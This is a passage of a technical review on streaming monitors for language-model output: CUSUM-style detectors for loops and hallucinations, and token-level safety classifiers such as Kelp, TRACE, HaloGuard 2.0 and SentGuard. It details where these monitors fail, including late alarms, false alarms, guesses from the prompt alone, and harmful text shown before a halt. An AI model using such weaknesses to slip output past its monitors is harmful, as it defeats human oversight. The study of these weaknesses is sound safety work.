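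The predictions are made before the language model generates any text, using only the question and the choice of model. On new questions, their squared error averaged over all token budgets was 0.0910, compared with 0.0996 for a baseline that ignored the question and assumed constant finishing rates. The improvement is modest, and no one has yet shown how much it would grow if the predictions also used the unfinished text.

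### Why token log-probability is a poor signal

In Yang and colleagues' experiment on candidate tokens, ranking the candidates by log-probability picked the one with the higher success rate 50.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

Subtracting the expected log-probability from each token's log-probability gives a score that averages zero whatever the model is writing. The expected value is minus the entropy $H_t$ of the next-token distribution, so the centred score is $\ln p(x_t)+H_t$. In a repetition loop, for example, the model might give the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The entropy is then 0.056, so the centred score is +0.046 when the loop continues and −4.55 when it breaks. Each score stays close to zero while the loop lasts, so a confident loop looks normal.

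*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* tested this score on synthetic streams, with 100 of each type. The monitor raised an alarm when the running sum left a band around zero. This happened on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops, so the monitor did worse than chance at telling the two apart. The false alarms occurred partly because the band allows for a single check, not repeated ones. The detection rate was low because the score gives the sum no drift on confident loops, so the sum leaves the band only by chance.

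The replacement, a CUSUM on a score that directly measures repetition, caught every loop and raised no alarm on healthy streams. The test is weak because the researchers built the loops out of the same repetition that the score measures.

The detector did worse on real text, which the researchers produced by running a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. At first it raised an alarm on 93–95% of the responses. Its baseline for a normal score was 0.15, but healthy responses averaged 0.23, so the sum drifted upward even when nothing was wrong. With the baseline raised to 0.41, the false-alarm rate was still about 20%, against a nominal 5%. On a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the detector caught 46% of the bad responses, and 61% of its alarms were correct.

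Severe loops occurred in only 1% of the compressed model's responses. Far more often, the model failed to stop, and 49% of its wrong responses and 6% of its correct ones reached the token limit. Flagging every response that reached the limit would have caught slightly more failures than the detector, with less than a third as many false alarms, but only after the model had used all its tokens.

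## Experiments on hallucination, where the first wrong token is labelled

Measuring detection delay requires knowing when the output went wrong. That moment is often unclear in a mathematical solution, but when a model answers from a supplied document, annotators can mark the exact words that the document does not support. Itkin used such labels to test how soon a CUSUM with a learned score and several simpler detectors raise an alarm after an error begins.

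### The corpus and the pattern of its labels

The labels come from the *RAGTruth* corpus (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six language models from 2023 were each given source material and asked to answer a question, summarise a news story or describe a restaurant. In the 17,790 responses, two annotators independently marked every passage that contradicted the source or added to it. For example, one model wrote that 3D ultrasound pictures are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the annotators marked the phrase because the source said 24 to 30 weeks. They also marked statements that might be true but that the source does not mention, such as a restaurant accepting credit cards. A hallucination in this corpus is therefore a statement that the source does not support, even if it is true.

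Itkin's test set has 2,700 of these responses, averaging about 126 tokens, and 943 of them contain a hallucination. Itkin models the labels as a two-state chain, good or hallucinated, in which each label's probability depends only on the previous label. The onset probability of 0.0044 per token and the average hallucinated passage of about 11 tokens, given earlier, come from this model. Adding a second, third and fourth earlier label each improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.35%, so the simple model captures nearly all of the pattern.

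### Delay at a matched rate of false alarms

Every detector used the same 33 features per token, including the output of a second model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. Itkin compared the detectors at an average run length of 100 tokens, measured on the clean responses joined end to end. An alarm at or after the onset counts as a catch, and an earlier alarm or no alarm counts as a miss.

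| Detector | Mean delay when caught (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, plain threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| Lorden's floor | 1.3 | – |

Logistic regression gives a linear score, while the trees can combine features nonlinearly. Itkin calls the recurrent network a learned CUSUM because training it on labelled tokens pushes its output towards the log-likelihood ratio that a classical CUSUM requires.

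The network with an explicit CUSUM was nearly three times as fast as logistic regression, but only on the 24% of onsets that it caught. When Itkin counted the delay for each missed onset as the number of tokens remaining after it, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The same detector caught more onsets when its threshold was stricter. It caught 19% at an average run length of 50, 24% at 100 and 32% at 200. This is because a loose threshold often sets off an alarm before the onset, which counts as a miss. At an average run length of 100, the detector's power is higher than 24% because power also counts early alarms on bad responses.

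A useful baseline is a monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm at each token with probability 1%. In a 140-token response with the onset at token 65, it catches the onset 28% of the time, with an average delay of 33 tokens. Adding a penalty for misses raises the average delay to 63 tokens. This benchmark is rough because real onsets vary in position, but logistic regression did little better. The learned CUSUM was clearly faster than the random monitor, which is good evidence that the CUSUM score contains information about the onset.

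### What this means for a single answer

An average run length of 100 tokens means 1.2 false alarms per clean 120-token answer on average, even if the alarms cluster in some answers. That is about 2,100 false alarms over the 1,757 clean answers, compared with about 226 onsets caught. Itkin does not report what share of clean answers had at least one false alarm. The strictest setting tested, an average run length of 200, still gives 0.6 false alarms per clean answer. Keeping false alarms to about 1% of answers would require an average run length of about 10,000.

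The delay is also long compared with the errors, since only about a third of hallucinated passages last longer than 11 tokens. By the time of an average alarm, the model has usually finished the unsupported claim and the user may have read it. The alarm could still prompt a correction or stop the model from building on the claim.

Any alarm after the onset counts as a catch, even one 50 tokens later, so some catches may not be responses to the first error. A late alarm may be caused by a second hallucinated passage, since the bad responses in RAGTruth contain an average of 1.9, or it may be a false alarm that happened to come after the first.

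### A better score helped more than accumulation

Itkin split the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens into three steps. Replacing logistic regression with boosted trees saved 12.9 tokens (95% confidence interval: 8.8 to 17.0). Adding a CUSUM to the trees' scores saved another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1). Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved 1.9, which is within sampling error. When Itkin retrained the models with five random seeds, the CUSUM saved an average of 3.4 tokens and the recurrent network 0.9.

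About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from scoring each token better. CUSUM contributed less, but consistently. However, each detector's delay is averaged only over the onsets it caught. The trees with a plain threshold caught 40% of onsets, while the network with CUSUM caught only 24%, so the network may look faster partly because it missed harder cases.

The learned score also captures only 0.78 nats per token of the estimated 3.5 in the features. Nearly all of this loss occurs when the network reduces 33 features to one number. CUSUM adds very little, since it is within about 10% of the best possible rate for that score.

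Itkin tried to recover the missing information in several ways:

- **More features.** Sampling five alternative answers and measuring how far they contradicted each sentence added an estimated 0.83 nats to the features. The delay with misses included did not improve (51.3 tokens before and 52.6 after, on the subset tested).
- **A different training objective.** Penalising variation in the score on clean tokens made the score steadier, but it also brought the averages for good and hallucinated tokens closer together in the same proportion.
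- **Several numbers instead of one.** Accumulating the network's 64 internal values gave delays of 12.7 and 18.1 tokens with two different methods, compared with 11.5 for the single score.

Itkin's explanation is that hallucinated tokens differ from good ones more in the spread of their features than in the averages. The difference in averages accounts for only 0.40 nats. A detector designed to use changes in spread did catch 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, at a similar delay.

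Another possibility is that the features contain less information than the estimate suggests. The 3.5-nat estimate assumes each feature is normally distributed and independent of the others, and a CUSUM built on that assumption was the slowest detector, at about 41 tokens. The alternative estimate of 2.8 nats would reduce the shortfall to 3.6-fold. Some features also cover a window of neighbouring tokens, so consecutive tokens partly repeat the same evidence. Itkin acknowledges that this makes the 1.3-token floor too low. A higher floor would narrow the gap between the detectors and the floor, not widen it as Itkin concludes.

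### One corpus with many missing labels

All of Itkin's numbers come from RAGTruth, where hallucination rates depend heavily on the type of task. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 69% of restaurant descriptions but only about 30% of answers and summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that flags every restaurant description and nothing else. Its AUC was 0.71 on responses from Llama-2-7B. ReDeEP, a leading detector, reached 0.73 on the same mixture of tasks, but between 0.40 and 0.64 within each task.

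That comparison concerns whole responses, and a score that only identified restaurant descriptions could not show where a hallucination starts. Such a score could still affect which responses set off alarms, because Itkin pools the three tasks. Detectors may also fail on other data. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another question-answering dataset, the AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55.

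The labels are incomplete. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-examined 2,675 responses from the evaluation set. They had a language model flag possible labelling errors, and two of the researchers reviewed all 1,546 flagged cases. They found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had. On a subset of 408 answers and summaries, an earlier review by other annotators had raised the number of hallucinated passages from 86 to 865.

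Some of Itkin's false alarms may therefore be correct, and some alarms that seem early may be reactions to a previous, unlabelled error. Missing labels would make the detectors look worse than they are. They also make the onset probability of 0.0044 too low, and they may have weakened the learned scores, since Itkin trained the detectors on labels from the same corpus.

### Where in a false passage the evidence lies

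CUSUM works best when every token after the onset provides fresh evidence. For simple measures of the model's uncertainty, most of the evidence is in the first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed the next-token probabilities for the RAGTruth responses of four open models. They tested how well the entropy of these probabilities separates hallucinated tokens from non-hallucinated ones. The AUC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written the first part of an invented name, the rest may be easy to predict.

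If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.7 nats of evidence per token, and an AUC of 0.55 to less than 0.02. A false passage with one token at 0.8 and ten at 0.55 would then supply about 0.9 nats, but a detector with an average run length of 100 needs about 4.6. Accumulating entropy would barely help, and a threshold low enough to detect the first token would cause many false alarms. Snel and Oh also found that the first token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

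Scores that compare the text with its source do better on later tokens. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) ran a separate language model over each finished answer twice, once with the source documents and once without. It used the difference in the model's activations at each token to judge whether the documents supported that token. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the full method reached an AUC of 0.94 over all tokens, compared with 0.47 for log-probability.

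Furumai and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring tokens improve detection, using average precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, averaged over thresholds. Chance would give about 0.05. The basic comparison scored 0.47. Adjusting for support that reaches a token through earlier parts of the answer raised this to 0.53. Smoothing the scores, which assumes that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label, raised it to 0.59.

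Smoothing helped as much as the better score here, and it accounted for a larger share of the gain than accumulation did in Itkin's experiment. But smoothing uses the tokens after each position as well as those before it, and a live monitor doesn't have the later tokens yet. Only the forward half of the calculation would work during generation, and the researchers did not test it separately.

### Invented names, dates and citations

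Many users ask questions without supplying a document, so a monitor has to judge claims against facts about the world. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) narrowed the problem to entities such as names, dates and citations. They prompted models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet label each entity by checking it with web search. They trained probes to predict these labels from the models' activations at each token.

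An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This suits errors that depend on one token, as in "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. A single high score is enough, so there is no need to accumulate evidence across tokens. There would be few tokens to accumulate it from anyway, since half of the marked passages are no longer than five tokens and 90% are no longer than 13.

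On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised this to 0.90. The best uncertainty measure reached only 0.71, even though it required sampling ten continuations before every entity. The probes did about as well on medical questions that were not in their training data. They transferred much better than the detectors Dubanowska and colleagues tested, perhaps because their training prompts covered many more subjects.

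The better probe detected 72% of the invented entities at a false-alarm rate of 10% per entity. At that rate, an answer with 20 correct entities would average two false alarms. Live use could produce more, because the evaluation does not count alarms on tokens outside the marked entities.

Obeso and colleagues also tested the probe as a stopping rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, a false-alarm rate of about 50% per correct answer. The researchers consider the method impractical at that rate.

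Labelling errors may account for some of the probe's apparent mistakes. In a test, the labelling system found 81% of 904 deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct entities. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

### Errors in long reasoning

In a long chain of reasoning, a model can make an error and later correct it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two probes. One estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the other estimates whether the reasoning so far rests on an error. Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 sentences from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and people checked a sample of the labels.

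The sentence probe reached AUCs of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.93 on the three models, but it was weakest on early errors, where an alarm would be most useful. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a fixed threshold, it caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of the reasoning and more than 80% of those in the last third. Its overall accuracy on this model implies that it also flagged roughly 11% of the correct sentences. At that rate, an error-free chain of 23 sentences, the average length, would set off two or three false alarms. Lu and colleagues do not set the threshold to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate per trajectory.

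The second probe classifies the whole chain at its last sentence. The table compares its accuracy with that of always predicting the more common class, assuming the test sets have the same share of hallucinated answers as the full dataset.

| Model writing the reasoning | Probe's accuracy | Always the more common verdict | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 73% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 67% | 0.81 |
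| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 88% | 52% | 0.92 |

The improvement is large for the DeepSeek model and small for Llama. On Llama, the same probe has an AUC of 0.87 when the test pools sentences from all positions. One possible reason the pooled and final-sentence results differ is that hallucinated states become more common as the reasoning goes on. A score that merely rose with length would therefore detect some of them in the pooled test, but would be much less useful at the final sentence, where every chain is complete.

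In the examples that Lu and colleagues plot, the second probe's score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct sentences. They interpret this as a property of hallucination, but the training method may be partly responsible. It penalizes the second probe when its score is below the sentence probe's but not when it is above, which encourages fast rises but not equally fast falls. A monitor that stops generation when the score is high would then tend to interrupt models that have just corrected themselves.

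## Experiments on harmful text as it streams, and the cost of waiting

Annotators can mark the words where a summary departs from its source, but most datasets of harmful text have only one label per response. Designers of a streaming monitor therefore have to derive token scores from response labels. They also have to choose a rule for when the scores should stop the output, and decide whether users see text before or after it is checked.

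### Training on labels for whole responses

The simplest method is to train a classifier on complete responses and run it on every prefix. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this on FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 responses. A 7-billion-parameter classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless responses when it checked each one once, at the end, but flagged 36.8% at some point when it checked every prefix. Repeated checks explain part of the rise, and the classifier also had no unfinished responses in its training data.

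Their own system, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained with a label on every token. A language model marked the harmful sentences in each response, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. These labels are crude, since "kitchen" counts as harmful in a sentence about making poison in a kitchen. During training, a second output classifies the whole response, and the monitor is penalized if it classifies the response as harmful when no token has a high score. The 7-billion-parameter monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones.

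*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a probe with 20 million parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. Its training data has no token labels, so training relies on the assumption that a harmful response starts safe and ends harmful. The first ten tokens get the label "safe", the last ten get the label of the whole response, and penalties apply when the score in between jumps around or falls.

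With these assumptions, the same probe's F1, the harmonic mean of power and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), rose from 0.51 to 0.83 when any flagged token could stop the response. When the probe was judged by its score at the last token, F1 barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. But the assumption is false for responses that are harmful from the first word, which made up 98% of the unsafe responses in the first training set for *HaloGuard 2.0*.

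Other developers try to locate the onset, the point where the text becomes harmful. Alibaba's Qwen team does this to train Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of token-level safety classifiers. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, the team samples continuations and marks the onset at the earliest prefix from which most of them are unsafe, if a language model confirms it. HaloGuard's developers built a second training set in which they generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know each onset exactly.

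Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, start from an existing classifier for whole responses. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many, and select the features (typically 32) that best separate unsafe responses from safe ones. A token's score is a weighted sum of these features.

### Rules for halting

Kelp and NExT-Guard stop the text at the first token whose score crosses a threshold. The Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens and stops when the total reaches a chosen number $k$. Qwen3Guard-Stream stops after two flagged tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops after two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 or one score of at least 0.975. The single-score rule lets it catch a harmful answer only one token long.

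Each rule resembles a CUSUM with very coarse increments, in which a flagged token adds 1 to a sum. Stopping at the first crossing is a CUSUM with a threshold of 1, so it never combines evidence from different tokens. Stopping after two crossings in a row is a CUSUM with a threshold of 2, in which an unflagged token subtracts 1 and the sum can't go below zero. Equal and opposite increments are right only if an unflagged token is as strong a sign of safe text as a flagged one is of harmful text, for example if the monitor flags 10% of good tokens and 90% of bad ones. For the crude monitor described earlier, which flags 10% of good tokens and 40% of bad ones, an unflagged token should subtract less than a third of what a flagged token adds.

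The count of flagged tokens never falls, so a rule that raises an alarm when it reaches $k$ is very sensitive to the length of the output. The table shows the false-alarm rate if the monitor flags 1% of good tokens independently.

| Rule | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| First flagged token | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Five flagged tokens in total | 0.3% | 97% |

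In practice, flags cluster, which makes requiring two in a row less effective. If half of all false flags are followed by another, a false pair starts about once in 200 tokens, compared with once in 10,000 if flags were independent.

On FineHarm, raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced power from about 0.99 to 0.91. The best $k$ depends on response length, so a service would have to choose it again if its answers became longer. Subtracting a small amount for every token, as CUSUM does, would remove most of this dependence.

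Each HaloGuard score estimates whether the response so far is unsafe, so the scores, like value estimates, should not be summed. Requiring two high scores in a row filters out isolated spikes without summing.

A monitor can also check less often. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge the response at the end of each sentence. Their training data included many prefixes that end near the first unsafe sentence. On one benchmark, the model trained with these prefixes caught 83% of unsafe responses by the end of the first sentence, compared with 54% when trained only on complete responses.

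### Accumulated hazard and long answers

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, accumulate evidence explicitly. A small recurrent network uses the monitored model's activations to compute a hazard $q_t$ at each token. The hazard plays the role of the probability that the response turns harmful at that token, given that it has not done so already. The risk so far is

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

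Training compares the risk at the last token with the label of the whole response, so the network has to learn which tokens should get a high hazard. In the main experiments, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk reaches 0.5.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln(1-R_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} -\ln(1-q_i)$$

The alarm is raised when this sum reaches ln 2, or 0.69. One token with a hazard of 0.5 is enough to raise it, as are 693 tokens with a hazard of 0.001 each. If the hazard stays at 0.001, the risk rises from 9.5% after 100 tokens to 39% after 500 and 63% after 1,000, even though nothing in the text has changed.

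Shiryaev's test gives the same figures if $\rho$ is 0.001 and the scores carry no information. Unlike Shiryaev's probability or a CUSUM, TRACE's risk can never fall, because no hazard is negative. A long harmless answer can therefore cross the threshold as many small hazards accumulate.

The design takes response length into account only when setting the starting hazard. Before training, Garg and colleagues choose it so that the risk at the average response length equals the share of harmful responses in the training data. If a third of the responses were harmful and the average length were 300 tokens, the starting hazard would be 0.00135, and a 1,000-token response would have a risk of 74%. Training then lowers the hazard on safe text, since the target for a long safe response is zero. But neither the formula nor the threshold changes with length, so a safe response of 2,048 tokens, the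 longest in the experiments, avoids an alarm only if its average hazard stays below about 0.00034.

Garg and colleagues also measured false alarms by response length, using a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. On S-Eval, one of their two test sets, most of the false alarms fell on the longest fifth of safe responses. Kelp had the same problem on these responses even though it uses the highest score so far instead of a sum, so accumulated hazard can't be the only cause. Long responses give a monitor more chances to be wrong, and the long safe ones may also be the ones that discuss a dangerous subject in detail, while refusals are short. Calibrating on held-out data would limit the overall false-alarm rate but not the concentration of false alarms on long responses.

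### Accuracy and stopping position

The results below come from different test sets, so only some of the rows are comparable. The ranges for Kelp and TRACE cover six combinations of language model and dataset from the same experiment.

| System | Test data | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (7B) | FineHarm | 0.97 | 2.3% |
| Kelp (20M probe) | WildGuard and S-Eval | 0.69–0.92 | 6.7–12.2% |
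| TRACE (19M probe) | WildGuard and S-Eval | 0.73–0.96 | 2.7–8.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | Six benchmarks | 0.84 | 14.3% |
| NExT-Guard (8B) | Three benchmarks | 0.84 | – |
| SentGuard (4B) | Five benchmarks | – | 7.4% |

Like the share of alarms that are correct, F1 depends on how common harmful responses are. A monitor with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.92 if half of the responses are harmful, but 0.26 if 1% are. Most of these test sets contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic does, so a deployed monitor's F1 would probably be much lower.

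Some of the leads are also fragile. TRACE beat Kelp in five of the six combinations, but Garg and colleagues had to retrain Kelp, and their version scored lower than the published one in five of the six. TRACE beats the published scores in four. NExT-Guard's average F1 is 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, but the whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 0.89 and the Qwen model 0.64. The Qwen model averages slightly higher on the other two benchmarks. HaloGuard's average includes a weak result on WildGuardTest, where it missed 30% of the harmful responses.

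Most systems stop harmful responses early. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped them after 18% of the tokens on average. Stopping then is not necessarily premature, because nearly half of the sentences in FineHarm's harmful responses are harmful, and a typical response has about 21 sentences. SentGuard needed between 5% and 27% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

An early alarm is hard to interpret without labels showing where the harm begins. Garg and colleagues compared TRACE and Kelp at the same nominal false-alarm rate on the language model InternLM3's responses to WildGuard prompts. The two methods caught almost the same share of harmful responses, but Kelp's median alarm came 3.7% of the way through the response, compared with 27.9% for TRACE. Kelp may have detected the harm sooner or raised the alarm before any harm appeared.

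### Early alarms and guesses from the topic

Fang and colleagues compared alarms with the unsafe tokens that annotators marked in 300 responses where the unsafe parts were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, tended to stop the text before the first unsafe token. NExT-Guard's stopping positions had nearly the same distribution as the positions of the first unsafe tokens. This is limited evidence that it stops at the right point in each response, because the distributions can match even if alarms come too early in some responses and too late in others.

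Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to overfitting on keywords. Qwen3Guard-Stream's early alarms may be partly due to its labels. If the labels place the onset of harm at the point from which most continuations turn out unsafe, the model has learned to forecast harm, and it can do so correctly before any harmful word appears.

A monitor can also make that forecast from the prompt alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* tests for this with two responses written for each of 332 prompts, one that stays safe and one that turns harmful partway through. A score that depends only on the prompt can't separate the two, just as a score that depends only on the task has a within-task AUC of 0.5. Before corrective training, the classifier stopped only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. Its median first alarm on the harmful responses came 40 tokens before the harmful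 text began.

The developers conclude that the classifier was judging the prompt, partly because it never stopped only the safe response in a pair. This argument goes too far, because a classifier that ignored the responses would treat both responses in a pair the same way, and this one stopped only the unsafe response in 46 pairs. The early alarms are better evidence that the prompt had most of the influence.

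In FineHarm, 98.8% of harmful responses answer harmful prompts, but so do 37.5% of harmless ones. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without using the response, would therefore catch 98.8% of harmful responses and stop 37.5% of harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier that Li, Sheng and colleagues ran on every prefix had almost exactly the same results, catching 98.4% and stopping 36.8%. The Streaming Content Monitor's false-alarm rate of 2.3% is far too low to be explained by the prompt alone.

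The topic alone can give a reasonable forecast of harm. In FineHarm, two-thirds of responses to harmful prompts are harmful, so an alarm at the first token of each would be right two-thirds of the time. But an operator could make the same forecast by checking the prompt before the model writes anything. Acting on that forecast would also block refusals and safety advice, and it would miss harm that follows an innocent request or a request that an attacker spreads over several turns.

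Correcting the classifier's false alarms takes matched examples. HaloGuard's developers first relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false-alarm rate halved, but power fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier learned to treat whole topics as safe. They then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 responses built around matched pairs, averaged its weights with the original's, and released the result. This raised the benchmark F1 from 0.73 to 0.84.

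The averaging lost some of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of development, the corrected copy caught 72.6% of mid-response onsets with a benchmark F1 of 0.76, while the equal average caught 47.6% with an F1 of 0.81. Developers who choose a monitor by its verdicts on whole responses can therefore choose one that is worse at detecting when a response turns harmful. SentGuard's main result has a related weakness, because its measure also counts alarms that came before anything unsafe. By that measure, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, compared with about 70% for Qwen3Guard-Stream's 8-billion-parameter model.

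Another remedy is to check each alarm before acting on it. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a token-level monitor that blocks a response at the word "overdose" although the response is about preventing one. When their monitor flags a token, a second process predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

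On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the second check reduced wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful text rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. A larger monitor also helps. Qwen3Guard-Stream's wrongful blocking rate on these requests was 28.4% with 0.6 billion parameters and 11.4% with 8 billion. These requests are unusually hard, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be lower.

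### Time per check, and what the user sees first

Probes add very little time. Generating 1,024 tokens from a 1,000-token prompt took 23.10 seconds with Kelp and 22.68 seconds without it, a difference of 0.42 milliseconds per token. TRACE takes 0.55 milliseconds per token on different hardware.

HaloGuard 2.0, a separate model, takes 22.2 milliseconds to score a token. It can score one token from each of 64 streams together in 23.7 milliseconds, which its developers report as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream. That is the computing time used per stream, but each token still waits about 24 milliseconds for its score.

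HaloGuard scores each token while the language model writes the next, so it can keep up only if the model writes at most about 45 tokens per second. At 80 tokens per second, a 160-token response takes 2.0 seconds to write but 3.6 seconds to check one token at a time. The operator then has to slow the output, let the checks fall behind, or score several tokens in one pass.

The table assumes a model that writes 40 tokens per second, or one every 25 milliseconds. Its response has 160 tokens in 16 sentences of ten tokens each, and everything from token 61 onward is harmful. The table also assumes that every monitor works perfectly, with token monitors raising the alarm at the second harmful token and sentence monitors at the end of the first harmful sentence. It uses Kelp's time for the probe, HaloGuard's for the separate token monitor and SentGuard's 36 milliseconds for longer checks. The last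 column gives the delay in finishing a harmless response of the same length.

| Check | First text appears | Harmful tokens shown | Added delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, each token held until checked | 25 ms | 1 | 67 ms |
| Separate model on each token, text shown at once | 25 ms | 2 | 0 |
| Each sentence, text shown at once | 25 ms | 11 | 0 |
| Each sentence, text held until checked | 286 ms | 0 | 36 ms |
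| Whole response, text shown at once | 25 ms | 100 | 0 |
| Whole response, text held until checked | 4,036 ms | 0 | 36 ms |

The first harmful sentence ends at token 70, after 1,750 milliseconds. The sentence monitor returns its verdict at 1,786 milliseconds, when the model has already written token 71. If the software shows text immediately, users have seen all 11 harmful tokens by then. If it holds each sentence until the verdict, they see none of them but wait about a quarter of a second longer for the first words.

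The added delay stays small only if the model keeps writing during the checks. Yu and colleagues simulated this by replaying responses with the same average length as in the example. Pausing the model for all 16 checks added 576 milliseconds. When the model wrote at 20 to 160 tokens per second, checking each sentence while it wrote the next added only the 36 milliseconds needed for the last check. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence faster than SentGuard can check one, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures leave out the wait for the first sentence.

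Token monitors can use a buffer too. HaloGuard 2.0's developers recommend holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe harms, because users otherwise see everything between the onset and the alarm. This only helps if the monitor detects the harm. Real monitors are slower than those in the table. If a monitor for harmful text had the average delay of 11.5 tokens that Itkin measured for hallucinations, covering that delay would take a buffer of 12 tokens, or 300 milliseconds at 40 tokens per second. Users would mainly notice that the text starts later, because it then appears at its normal speed.

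FreoStream's second check takes longer because it writes out its reasoning. If it writes 200 tokens at 200 tokens per second, the check takes one second, and the monitored model produces another 40 tokens before the halt. The operator must either show those tokens or pause the display for a second at every false alarm.

Monitors differ much more in the computing power they use than in their delay. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so beside a model with 8 billion parameters, a 20-million-parameter probe adds about 0.25% to the arithmetic, HaloGuard 2.0 about 10%, and an 8-billion-parameter monitor about 100%. A sentence monitor can use more computing power than its size suggests if it reprocesses the response from the beginning at every check. For the 160-token response, it would process 1,360 response tokens over 16 checks,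 unless it stores its earlier computations.

A separate model needs only the text, so it can monitor a language model that the operator reaches through another company's service. A probe needs the activations, and operators must train a new one for each language model, though they can reuse the labelled responses. When Garg and colleagues trained TRACE for one model on responses written by another, F1 stayed within 0.055 of its usual value.

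## Experiments comparing sequential tests with a single threshold

A monitor that reads a score at every step can raise an alarm when the latest score crosses a threshold, or combine all the scores so far into one measure of evidence. If the score were an exact value estimate, combining would add nothing, because the latest value would already contain all the evidence in the prefix. Learned scores are not exact, so only experiments can show which method works better. The two most direct comparisons seem to disagree. Sadhuka and colleagues found a clear advantage for combining scores, while Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold does about as well and raises alarms sooner.

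### How e-valuator works

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, accepts any verifier that gives a score after each step. The designer collects trajectories with known outcomes and randomly divides them into two equal groups.

One half of the data is used to train a small classifier for each step. The classifier for step 3, for example, is a logistic regression that uses the first three verifier scores to estimate the probability that the trajectory will succeed. Multiplying the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds of success gives a likelihood ratio, as in the formula for an exact value estimate.

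Suppose that 60% of trajectories succeed, and that after scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 the classifier estimates a 25% chance of success. The odds of failure are then 3, and the overall odds of success are 1.5. Multiplying them gives a ratio of 4.5, which means the three scores are an estimated 4.5 times as probable in a failure as in a success.

E-valuator uses the other half of the data to set the threshold. It records the highest ratio on each successful trajectory and applies the binomial rule for sorted worst scores. If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold without this half of the data. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a randomised version of Ville's threshold on the estimated ratios, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the target on four of six datasets.

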